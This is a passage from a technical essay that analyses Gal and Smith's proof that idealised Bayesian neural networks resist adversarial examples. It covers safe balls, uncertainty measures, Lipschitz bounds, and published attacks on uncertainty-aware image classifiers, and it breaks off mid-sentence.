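No model can satisfy Definition 5 as literally written. Gal and Smith assume that the averaged prediction is continuous, and their safe balls do not include their edges. By continuity, the probability on the edge of a ball is still at least 0.9 (or at most 0.1 for class 0). The definition requires the mutual information there to exceed 0.47 bits, but it cannot, because the predictive entropy is at most 0.47 bits. The balls also cannot fill the whole space and leave no edge, because the probability has to pass through 0.5 somewhere between a point of class 0 and a point of class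 1.

Requiring a predictive entropy of at least H(ε) outside the balls removes the contradiction. The GP with one observation meets this version of the condition exactly, with a ball of radius 0.608ℓ. Mutual information still helps explain why a model is unsure, but refusing to predict protects against a confident error whatever the source of the uncertainty.

*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) describes networks with local activation functions whose output mean and variance both go to zero far from the data. If such a network were used for binary classification with a probit link, every function in the posterior would give a probability of 0.5 there. The predictive entropy would therefore be at its maximum of one bit, even though the mutual information would be zero.

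A single RBF network behaves the same way. It has only one setting of the weights, so its mutual information is zero everywhere. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that its predictions become nearly uniform at a distance one can calculate. Suppose each unit's response decays as exp(−γr²). With K classes, every class probability is within τ of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest centre satisfies

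r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln( A / ln(1 + Kτ) )

A measures how much the output weights differ between classes. For two classes and τ = 0.4, which keeps both probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, A = 10 gives a distance of 1.68/√γ. Making A a thousand times larger increases the distance only to 3.12/√γ.

### How the activation function and the prior set the kernel

For a BNN, nobody chooses ℓ directly. It follows from the activation function and the prior over weights. Gal and Smith's main example of a suitable architecture is a network with one hidden layer of sine units, which converges to a GP with the squared-exponential kernel as the layer grows. Meronen and colleagues give a short derivation. Let each hidden unit compute √2·sin(wx + b), with b spread evenly over a full cycle. The average over b of the product of the unit's values at two inputs x and x′ is

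average of 2·sin(wx + b)·sin(wx′ + b) = cos(w(x − x′))

The kernel depends only on the difference between the inputs, so it is stationary, meaning it is the same everywhere in the input space. If w has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1/ℓ, averaging the cosine over w gives exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ. The prior over the output weights sets the overall variance.

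A routine choice of prior therefore determines the safe radius. A standard deviation of 1 on the input weights gives ℓ = 1. If only one training image is close enough to matter, and the other settings are as in the worked example, the safe ball has an ℓ2 radius of 0.61. Changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 digit by 0.022 moves the image to the edge of this ball. The GP would then be too uncertain to classify a digit with a little noise on it, unless other training images support the label or the kernel includes the right invariances.

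Other priors over w give other kernels. Meronen and colleagues showed that a Student-t prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, gives the Matérn family of kernels, whose functions can be much rougher. They also proved that triangular waves and a periodic version of the ReLU can replace the sine.

All this concerns infinitely wide networks. For finite ones, Gal and Smith rely on *Improving the Gaussian Process Sparse Spectrum Approximation* (Gal and Turner, 2015), which approximated a GP with at most a few dozen cosine units. On atmospheric carbon dioxide data, the model's uncertainty grew away from the observed dates, as a full GP's does. On solar data with missing segments, its uncertainty inside the gaps was smaller than a full GP's. Versions without a distribution over the frequencies overfitted with high confidence. These were regression problems with one input variable, so they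 provide little evidence about whether a finite sine network satisfies Definition 5 on images.

A sum of cosines with fixed frequencies is also periodic, as Gal and Turner point out. Its kernel rises again at a distance, so the model may treat an input far from the data as though it were close. Keeping the frequencies uncertain makes the correlation decay with distance.

One can also train a BNN's prior to imitate a chosen GP. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that the imitation is reliable only within the range of the training inputs, although a learned periodic activation extended the imitation beyond that range.

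### ReLU networks far from the data

Most modern image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Gal and Smith write that deep ReLU BNNs have also been observed to become more uncertain away from the data. Later theory shows that whether this happens depends heavily on the details.

An ordinary ReLU network, with no distribution over its weights, approaches certainty in almost every direction as inputs move far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved this using the fact that the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each. Because there are finitely many regions, an input x multiplied by a growing factor s eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each class's score is a linear function of s, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and the highest probability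 tends to 1. The only exceptions are regions where two classes have scores with identical slopes, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a trained network.

Rescaling the outputs after training cannot prevent this. Rejecting low-confidence inputs cannot prevent it either, because the confidence is high. But the theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

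*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that, with two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the limit below 1. Far out along a ray, the mean score grows in proportion to s. The standard deviation of the score does too, because the uncertain weights multiply the input. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation therefore approaches a constant, and so does the averaged probability. A distribution over the last layer's weights alone is enough.

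A limit below 1 may still be above 0.9. When s is very large, nearly every sampled network gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average tends to the share of networks that favor the predicted class. If the scores are Gaussian, this share is Φ(a/b), which is below 0.9 only if b is more than 0.78 times a. Each network's prediction then has almost no entropy, so mutual information and predictive entropy are nearly equal.

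Kristiadi and colleagues tested the idea with a Laplace approximation, which takes a trained network and fits a Gaussian around its weights using the curvature of the loss. They built two-class tasks from the pairs of classes hardest to tell apart, then gave the networks images of random noise multiplied by 100. Making the last layer Bayesian lowered average confidence on these images from 100% to 67.5% for an MNIST network and from 98.9% to 50.6% for a CIFAR-10 network.

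The treatment also made the networks less confident on ordinary test images. Average confidence fell from 99.9% to 79.4% on MNIST and from 96.3% to 76.4% on CIFAR-10. A two-class network's confidence is never below 50%, so an average of 79.4% means that at least a quarter of the MNIST test images had a confidence below 90%. With ε = 0.1, the network would give no answer for these images.

This trade-off follows from the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that increasing the prior variance lowers the confidence of such a network at every input, including the training data. They chose the variance by rewarding high confidence on validation images and low confidence on noise.

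The proof covers only two classes, and the results for ten classes were uneven. The MNIST network with a Bayesian last layer was still 99.9% confident on noise multiplied by 2,000. A richer approximation over all layers reduced that confidence to 55.6%.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, makes the limit exactly uniform. The variance of a finite ReLU BNN grows with the square of the distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. The paper adds a GP made of infinitely many ReLU units, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation eventually outgrows the mean. In one dimension, the added variance at a distance x from the centre of the data is σ²x³/3, where σ² is an adjustable scale. This is 333σ² at x = 10 but only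 0.0003σ² at x = 0.1. The researchers wanted the added variance to be negligible near the data so that ordinary predictions would not change, but this means it also does little to hinder an attacker who makes small changes.

Hein and colleagues took a more direct approach and trained the network to be uncertain. Gal and Smith had argued that this is impossible for an ordinary network because there are infinitely many points outside the training set. Hein and colleagues trained on noise images, searching near each one for the image with the highest confidence, much as adversarial training does. This greatly reduced confidence far from the data without hurting accuracy, but it gives no guarantee about inputs the search did not reach.

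Grefsrud and colleagues tested several common methods on data with known class probabilities. Most of the data lay within 30 units of the origin. At distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000, ReLU ensembles and networks with Monte Carlo dropout generally gave one class a probability of about 1, with almost no uncertainty. The GP gave about 0.5. Some other training settings produced less extreme probabilities, but those networks also did poorly on ordinary data. Replacing ReLU with the bounded tanh function sometimes helped the ensembles, but not consistently. These methods only approximate a posterior, so the result does not show what an exact ReLU BNN would do.

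### The gaps between training points

An attacker limited to small perturbations stays close to the data, so for Definition 5, the uncertainty in the gaps between training points matters more than its limit at infinity. ReLU priors are also problematic in these gaps.

Part of the reason is that a ReLU kernel is not stationary. As *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) explains, the squared-exponential kernel gives every input the same prior variance. Under a ReLU kernel, the prior variance depends on the input's distance from the origin. An input may therefore have low uncertainty simply because of where it lies, even if no training point is close to it.

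*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) tests this on two concentric rings, a two-dimensional version of the spheres dataset. With the squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty was high enough to flag outliers both in the centre and between the rings. ReLU networks of finite and infinite width did not achieve this.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) gives a more specific explanation, based on a regression problem with one input. Functions drawn from the ReLU prior were almost straight lines over the range of interest. A line like this can vary little between two clusters of data once it fits both, so the sampled functions agree there even when they are wrong. A prior built from random features kept the functions apart in the gaps, and shortening its lengthscale let them separate closer to the observations.

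## The proof step by step, and what it establishes

Let p(x) be the averaged probability that an idealised BNN gives to class 1 at an input x. Gal and Smith assume that p is continuous, so a small enough change to x changes p very little. They use this in Lemma 1 to obtain the safe balls.

At a point x in the enlarged training set with label 1, an idealised model has p(x) = 1. Because p is continuous, there is some distance δ > 0 such that p(x′) > 1 − ε for every x′ closer to x than δ. The model therefore gives the same confident answer throughout a ball of radius δ around x. If the label is 0, the same argument gives a ball in which p(x′) < ε. The radius may differ between training points.

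The main result, Theorem 1, is that an idealised BNN cannot have adversarial examples. The proof considers two cases:

- If x′ is inside a safe ball, Lemma 1 applies. The model is confident and gives x′ the label of the training point at the centre.
- If x′ is outside all the safe balls, the second condition gives I(x′) > H(ε), which, as shown earlier, forces p(x′) to lie between ε and 1 − ε. The model is not confident.

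A garbage image far from the data falls under the second case and gets no confident answer.

Gal and Smith say that the proof extends easily to more than two classes. The entropy threshold then has to rise. With ten classes, a prediction that gives one class 90% can spread the other 10% over the remaining nine, so its entropy can be as high as 0.47 + 0.1 × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.79 bits. Mutual information outside the balls would therefore have to exceed 0.79 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for two classes.

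### The gap between opposite answers

The proof covers only briefly the case where a small perturbation moves a photograph from a cat ball into a dog ball. The model changes its answer and is confident both times, which fits the definition of an adversarial example. Gal and Smith count the altered photograph as correctly classified because it has the same label as the centre of its new ball. That is reasonable if the photograph now shows a dog, but the proof does not establish how far apart the two balls are.

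They cannot overlap. A shared point would need p above 1 − ε and also below ε, which is impossible when ε is less than 0.5. To find out how wide the gap is, one needs the Lipschitz constant L, the most that p can change per unit of distance. If the model is confident of class 1 at x and of class 0 at x′, the two probabilities differ by more than 1 − 2ε, so

‖x − x′‖ > (1 − 2ε)/L

With ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.8/L. An attacker with a budget ρ no larger than this cannot turn a confident answer into the opposite confident answer. The bound depends only on L, not on either of the two conditions.

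If the closest two training points with opposite labels are a distance d apart, p has to go from 1 to 0 over that distance, so L is at least 1/d and the guaranteed gap is at most 0.8d. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured d under the ℓ∞ norm for four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Their figures for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes) leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

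| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes (d) | Largest possible guaranteed gap (0.8d) | Usual attack budget (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.17 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.005 |

The training images therefore allow a gap of at least twice the usual perturbation budget on every dataset. Whether a trained model has such a gap depends on how steeply its output changes.

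### How much the second condition assumes

The second condition already contains most of the theorem's conclusion. Definition 5 requires the model to be uncertain outside the balls, and the proof adds only the inequality between mutual information and predictive entropy.

Gal and Smith show that an idealised BNN would have no adversarial examples, but not that one exists. They acknowledge this in their own critique of the proof: "Ours is not an 'existence' proof." They add that some architectures cannot satisfy the definition, and that some GPs fail too because their uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all. For them, the interesting question is whether real BNNs, with the inference methods available, come close to satisfying the definition, and they try to answer it by experiment.

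The theorem still helps because it replaces a question about every possible attack with one about the model's uncertainty. No finite experiment can confirm that a model is uncertain at every input outside the balls, but finding one garbage image that the model classifies confidently disproves it.

The proof also treats a prediction as correct when it matches the label of the ball's centre. A valid input of the other class might lie inside the ball, like the one 0.3ℓ from the training point in the GP example, and the model would then confidently misclassify it. This cannot happen if the enlarged training set contains every valid input, because that input then has its own ball with the right label. It can happen if the set contains only shifted copies of the training images. When it does, the missing invariance causes an error, whereas usually it would only reduce coverage.

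### The size of the safe balls

Lemma 1 guarantees that each ball has a positive radius, but the balls could all be smaller than any perturbation of interest. The model would then avoid confident errors by giving uncertain predictions on almost every input an attacker could produce.

The radii of the balls may not even have a positive lower bound. With finitely many points, the smallest radius is one, but the enlarged training set can be infinite. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with a class 1 point at every whole number n from 2 upwards and a class 0 point at each n + 1/n. Every point has a safe ball, but the radius at n must be less than 1/n, so the radii shrink towards zero as n grows.

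The balls have a common minimum radius if the enlarged training set is bounded, as it is for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Since p is continuous and equals 1 at every point of class 1, it also equals 1 at any limit of such points. Adding these limits to the class 1 points makes the set closed as well as bounded, and therefore compact in ordinary space. The inputs with p ≤ 1 − ε form a closed set that shares no point with this compact set, so the two sets are a positive distance apart. That distance can serve as the radius of every class 1 ball. The same argument works for class 0.

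Compactness does not show how large the minimum radius is, but if the network's Lipschitz constant L is known, the radius is at least ε/L. The easiest way to bound L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting bound is usually far too pessimistic.

Suppose a network has ten layers, with ReLU units between them and a sigmoid output. Each layer can stretch a change by a factor of up to 3, and the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so L is at most 3¹⁰/4 ≈ 14,800. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.000007. The smallest change that an 8-bit file can record in one pixel is about 0.004, so the guaranteed ball contains no 8-bit image except the training image. The true ball may be much larger, but this calculation cannot establish that.

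### Steepness and uncertainty

Gal and Smith suspected a relation between a BNN's Lipschitz constant and its uncertainty, and one direction is easy to prove. Suppose every network in the posterior gives the same class probability 1 at a training point and has a Lipschitz constant of at most C. At a distance r from that point, every network still gives the class a probability of at least 1 − Cr. This probability is above 1 − ε at any distance less than ε/C, so for small ε the model cannot be uncertain there.

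*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) derives a similar limit for networks trained from different random seeds. If the networks agree exactly at one input, the variance of their outputs at a distance r is at most

3(C̄² + average of C²) · r²

where C̄ is the Lipschitz constant of the averaged network and C that of an individual one.

Both results set upper limits on how fast uncertainty can rise when the networks are smooth. The second condition requires a lower limit, and steepness does not provide one, because steep networks can all change in the same direction and agree with each other at every point.

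In *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, Blaas and Roberts (2021) tested whether a smoother BNN is harder to attack. They trained small BNNs by variational inference on 5,000 MNIST digits and varied the prior variance of the weights. Reducing the variance from 10 to 1 and then to 0.1 lowered the estimated ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the class scores from 32.6 to 7.6 and then 3.7. Accuracy against PGD with ρ = 0.1 rose from 20.5% to 30.9%, then fell to 23.6%.

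On Fashion-MNIST, the same reductions in variance lowered accuracy under attack from 8.8% to 8.3% and then 6.2%. Blaas and Roberts suggest that the prior might also change the margin between the two highest class scores, although they note that some of their results are evidence against this. They counted every wrong label as a failure, however uncertain the model was, so the experiment does not directly test the gap between confident answers.

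### The contradiction at the edge

Read literally, Theorem 1 applies to no model, because Definition 5 cannot hold at the edge of the region that the safe balls cover. The model is still too confident there for its mutual information to exceed H(ε).

Including the edges in the balls does not help a network with a sigmoid output. Each sampled network's prediction still has some entropy at an edge point, so the mutual information is strictly below H(ε) there and, by continuity, just outside the balls.

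Replacing mutual information with predictive entropy fixes the definition for a GP with one training point, but not for a GP with several. Where two balls overlap, the surface of their union has a sharp crease. The region where a GP is confident normally has a smooth edge, so the balls cannot fill it exactly, and some confident inputs lie outside them.

A looser definition also avoids this. It requires every confident input to lie within a chosen distance R of a training point with the same label. A confident answer is then correct whenever the true label cannot change within R of a training point. This keeps the theorem's idea that the model should be confident only where its training data justify it.

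One can even keep mutual information by requiring it to exceed H(ε) at every input farther than R from the training points. In the worked example with one observation, the GP stops being confident at 0.61ℓ, and its mutual information stays above 0.47 bits beyond ℓ. Setting R = ℓ lets the mutual information rise between 0.61ℓ and ℓ, which removes the contradiction.

### Forcing the model to answer "don't know"

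The theorem allows an attacker to turn a correct answer into "don't know", and this can take a much smaller perturbation than a confident error. At a training point of class 1, p = 1. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed distances are:

- 0.1/L before the model can stop being confident
- 0.5/L before the other label can become more probable
- 0.9/L before the model can confidently give the other label

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) defines an underconfidence attack as an attempt to raise a model's uncertainty. The paper classes this as a threat to availability, because users start to disregard the model's answers. In its medical example, the attack creates unnecessary work for a doctor who examines the uncertain cases. The experiments covered only the opposite attack, which lowers uncertainty.

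*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) points out that studies typically attach no penalty to rejecting altered inputs. A defence can then reject many slightly altered images that it could have classified correctly. The paper proposes a penalty that is highest for the smallest perturbations, since rejecting those is least justified. On CIFAR-10, a defence trained to account for this penalty had a total loss at least 7.3% lower than that of existing methods.

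In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) set a stricter standard than Theorem 1. The model should remain confident enough to accept an altered image that it still labels correctly, and become uncertain enough to reject the image if the alteration causes an error. They found that several forms of adversarial training improved robust accuracy but made uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

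Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computation, letting a model answer "don't know" instead of always choosing a label at most doubles the distance within which it can avoid errors. Suppose a model classifies an ordinary input x correctly, and gives every input within ρ of x either the right label or "don't know". Then one can build a classifier that always chooses a label and is right everywhere within ρ/2 of x.

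When the original model outputs "don't know" for an altered input, the new classifier searches the points within ρ/2 of that input for one with a definite label, and returns that label. The search always succeeds because x itself is within range, and it cannot return a wrong label because every point it examines is within ρ of x.

The search would take far too much computation for a real network, but the construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr used the construction to check whether published results were plausible. The results reported for 12 of 14 methods for detecting adversarial examples implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

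The same reasoning applies to an idealised BNN. One with high coverage on photographs and a wide gap between opposite answers would also solve much of the ordinary problem of robust classification, at least in principle. Being allowed to answer "don't know" therefore does not make the theorem's conditions easy to meet.

### Robustness without the conditions

The two conditions are sufficient, but a model can resist attack without satisfying them. Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least a distance d apart, some classifier labels every input correctly and keeps the right label under any perturbation smaller than d/2. With two classes, one can write such a classifier as a probability:

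p(x) = 1/2 + (d₀(x) − d₁(x))/(2d), cut off at 0 and 1

Here d₀(x) and d₁(x) are the distances from x to the nearest valid inputs of class 0 and class 1. The Lipschitz constant of p is at most 1/d. This is the smallest value possible when the closest inputs of opposite classes are exactly d apart, so the guaranteed gap reaches its maximum of 0.8d. But p is a single fixed function with no posterior, so its mutual information is zero everywhere and it fails Definition 5.

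The formula shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to train one, because it requires knowing every valid input. It also gives a confident answer for a garbage image far from all the data if the image is closer to one class than to the other by more than 0.8d.

Networks with a built-in limit on L are a practical version of the same idea. For a network whose class scores have Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues give a radius within which the label cannot change:

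(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

If L = 1 and the highest score leads by 1.41, the radius is about 1. Computing it takes one pass through the network and no sampling from a posterior. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind for ImageNet, with one to two billion parameters. With a budget of 1, the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee was up to 8% higher than for earlier networks of this type.

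Brau and colleagues stress that such a guarantee shows an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, it gives the same wrong answer everywhere within the radius, and a garbage image can have a large radius too. To rule out confident answers to garbage, a model's confidence has to drop on inputs far from the data, which an RBF network achieves without a posterior.

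## Which idealised models satisfy both conditions

Gal and Smith write that their proof extends beyond BNNs to any idealised model that has the same invariances as its data and can detect when an input is far from all valid inputs. In an appendix, they compare seven candidates, each with a finite training set, on the two concentric spheres, where the relevant invariance is rotation.

| Model | Confident errors on the spheres | Confident garbage far away | Coverage |
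|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | Possible | Possible | Probably high |
| Rotation-invariant network | None | Possible | Full |
| BNN without the invariance | None | None | Low |
| BNN with the invariance | None | None | Full |
| RBF network | None | None | Low without the invariance, full with it |
| Nearest neighbour with a distance cut-off | None | None | Low |
| Nearest neighbour in feature space | None | None | Full if the features ignore rotation |

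The entries for BNNs and RBF networks assume that uncertainty rises fast enough, so they explain what the second condition implies without testing it. The later work on ReLU priors gives reason to doubt that assumption for BNNs with ReLU units.

"Low" coverage here means almost none. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training point, or "don't know" if that point is beyond the cut-off. The cut-off can be at most 0.3, the distance between the spheres, because with a larger one the classifier could confidently give a point on the outer sphere the label of the inner one. Random points on a sphere in 500 dimensions are much farther apart than 0.3, so the classifier will almost certainly return "don't know" for a new point. Bringing even 1% of the inner sphere within 0.3 of a training point would take more than 10^260 training points.

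### Adding a "don't know" class

A simpler idea is to give an ordinary network a third output for "don't know" and train it to give that output on garbage inputs. Gal and Smith argue that this fails even if the network is rotation-invariant. Two training points determine such a network's outputs at radii 1 and 1.3, but infinitely many other radii belong to the third class. No finite training set contains them all, and the network may be confidently wrong at any radius left out. BNNs and RBF networks are meant to become uncertain wherever data are missing, without training on garbage inputs.

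This argument rules out a guarantee, but training on garbage can still help, as Hein and colleagues found with noise images. On the spheres, a smooth network could probably learn the third class from a modest sample of radii, at least up to some maximum radius. Photographs can't be reduced to a single number like the radius. Garbage fills nearly all of pixel space, and an attacker needs to find only one place that the training missed.

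### Measuring distance in the right space

Nearest neighbour with a cut-off R satisfies the looser version of the second condition because it is confident only within R of a training point with the same label. However, R is difficult to choose. Gal and Smith point out that a good cut-off would be short where the data are dense and long where they are sparse. This is one reason they prefer BNNs, which allow a single threshold on the output probability.

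To raise coverage, they suggest measuring distance between features with the right invariances. On the spheres, the ideal feature is the radius. With two training points and a cut-off of 0.1, the classifier accepts radii between 0.9 and 1.1 as the inner sphere and radii between 1.2 and 1.4 as the outer sphere, and rejects everything else. It has full coverage and makes no confident predictions on garbage inputs. Moving a point by some distance changes its radius by at most that distance, so an attacker starting on either sphere needs a perturbation of at least 0.2 to get the opposite answer.

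The radius works because it ignores rotations and nothing else. Features that react to harmless changes reduce coverage, which violates the first condition. Features can violate the second condition by ignoring changes that matter, so that garbage looks like training data, or by magnifying small changes, so that a slightly altered cat looks like a dog. Nobody can write down the right features for photographs, so researchers' models take their features from a trained network.

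### Deep nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed DkNN, a classifier that finds the training images closest to a test image at every layer of a network and predicts the label most of them share. It also counts the neighbours with other labels and computes a credibility score by comparing that count with the counts for a held-out set of ordinary images. An image with little support in the training data should have low credibility. Papernot and McDaniel attacked DkNN by pushing an image's first-layer features towards those of an image from another class, with little success.

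A nearest-neighbour vote is hard to attack because each training image is either counted or not, which leaves no useful gradient. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced this all-or-nothing count with a smooth approximation and used gradient descent to bring an input image closer to training images of a wrong class in all layers at once. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, this lowered DkNN's accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%, whereas Papernot and McDaniel's attack lowered it only to 88.9%. *AdvKnn* (2019) describes another attack that approximates the missing gradients.

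Rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 stopped most of the attacked digits, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.2%, and 28% of the adversarial examples still passed. At ρ = 0.3, 43% passed. These examples passed even though Sitawarin and Wagner had not tried to maximise credibility. They still found credibility a better warning sign than an ordinary network's confidence.

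The accepted errors violate the second condition, and their neighbours in each layer show where the features went wrong. In Sitawarin and Wagner's example, an attacked 6 still had mostly 6s as neighbours in the first layer, but almost all its neighbours in the last layer were 5s, so a small change in the pixels had become a large change in the deeper features.

Deep features may even have made the classifier easier to fool. Under the ℓ2 version of the attack, the changes that fooled DkNN had an average size of 2.2, compared with 6.6 for nearest neighbours on raw pixels. But part of that gap may be due to a weak attack on the pixel classifier. Schott and colleagues attacked a pixel-based nearest-neighbour classifier with a range of methods and needed a median change of 1.5.

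Sitawarin and Wagner's follow-up, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), suggests that features from adversarial training or from training without labels can be more robust than those of an ordinary network. With adversarially trained features, however, some of the robustness comes from the training rather than the distance rule.

### Radial basis functions on learned features

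Two years after the theorem, Gal and Smith helped to build a modern RBF network called deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020). A deep network turns the image into features, which DUQ compares with one stored centroid per class. The closest centroid gives the label, and the distance to it measures the uncertainty. Training includes a gradient penalty to keep the features sensitive to changes in the image. DUQ matched the accuracy of ordinary networks and matched or beat ensembles at recognising unfamiliar images on difficult pairs of datasets.

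Unlike the shallow RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, DUQ can misclassify an adversarial example with high confidence, because its centroids lie in feature space. Ledda and colleagues explain that an attacker who moves an image's features towards the wrong centroid both changes the predicted label and lowers the uncertainty.

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested DUQ on the other half of Gal and Smith's definition, confident predictions on inputs unlike the training data. They trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs and evaluated them on house numbers from SVHN. A model rejected an image if its highest class probability was below 0.9, which corresponds to ε = 0.1. The attack was a form of PGD that raised the model's confidence in the class it already predicted.

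They also tested two models that put a GP on top of learned features. Spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which approximately preserves the distances between images in the features. Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) also constrains its features and fits its GP by variational inference. The table gives the share of house-number images each model rejected.

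| Model | Unaltered | ρ = 0.016 | ρ = 0.031 | ρ = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |

DUQ and SNGP fail the second condition, since a house number is not a valid input and should be labelled "don't know" with or without a small perturbation. At ρ = 0.016, the attack on SNGP changes a house number's ℓ2 distance from any photograph by at most 0.89, while a black image and a white one are 55 apart. If SNGP's uncertainty depended on distance between images, it should hardly have changed, so SNGP's constraint did not preserve distance well enough.

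DUE was much less robust when trained on MNIST. When Zeng and colleagues showed it images of letters, it rejected 69% of the unaltered letters but only 1% of those attacked with ρ = 0.1. DUQ did better, rejecting 98% before the attack and 78% after it. DUE's steady figures on house numbers may also reflect a weak attack. A larger budget ρ allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best attack can never do worse as ρ grows. But when Zeng and colleagues attacked an ordinary ensemble with a single step, its rejections rose from about 40% to 76% as ρ grew.

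### Recent tests of distance-aware models

Newer work confirms that distance in feature space is useful when there is no attack. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's features with each class's average and adjusts for how much the features normally vary. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that this distance detects unfamiliar images effectively and that rescaling the feature vectors to the same length consistently improves detection. The method assumes that every class has normally distributed features with the same covariance, but the paper found that this is often untrue in practice.

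*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared uncertainty estimates with a known measure of the model's excess risk. Estimates from a version of SNGP had a correlation of 0.65 with this measure, compared with 0.38 for those from a GP on features without the limit on stretching. The advantage may not come from preserving distances, because the limit also regularises the network. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg pass on a warning that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the architecture and training.

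Detection by distance fails when the attacker accounts for the detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 images with large ℓ2 changes of about 12, which are more like garbage images than ordinary adversarial examples. A Mahalanobis detector caught all of them at first. When the attacker added a small penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, the detector caught none, and the attack still fooled the classifier at least 99% of the time. A detector fitted to separate data did no better, so the attacker did not need to know the detector's exact parameters. Adversarial training did not prevent the evasion either.

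*Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) tested an SNGP variant that makes numerical predictions from machine data, using FGSM attacks of increasing size. The predictions stayed stable and the uncertainty bands hardly widened, which the paper presents as robustness. That is reasonable as long as the predictions remain accurate. But a model that met the second condition would become less certain as its input moved far from the training data, so the result is no evidence that this variant meets it.

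### Generative classifiers

Another way to recognise unfamiliar inputs is to model what the data look like. A generative classifier learns a distribution p(x | y) of images for each class and applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

This also gives the density p(x), which should be low for garbage and for adversarial images that lie off the data manifold. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) built generative classifiers from variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. They proposed rejecting an image if p(x) or its joint density with the predicted label is too low, or if the class probabilities look unusual for that label. If the model of the data were accurate, an accepted image would be close to the manifold of its predicted class.

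The approach worked well on MNIST, but fully generative versions classified fewer than half of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they failed the first condition even without an attack. Li and colleagues therefore applied the generative classifier to features from an ordinary trained network for ten-class CIFAR-10. In their main tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the version that Li and colleagues had found most robust. The classifier was noisy enough to mislabel 5–10% of attempts on unaltered digits. Of the four terms in its class scores, only the one for predicting the label differed much between classes, so reconstruction quality had little influence on the predicted class. Using PGD against that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST (ρ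 = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ρ = 8/255).

The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues then altered each CIFAR-10 image until its features matched those of a real image from another class, which fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. They tested only the detector that flags unusual class probabilities, not the two based on density. But on CIFAR-10 the density is also computed from the features, so an image with matching features should pass those detectors too. The accepted errors violate the second condition for the same reason as DUQ's.

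Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, came closer to satisfying it. Their analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) model has a separate autoencoder for each digit and searches for the code with which each one best reproduces the image. If ℓ_y is the resulting log-likelihood score for class y, the class probabilities are

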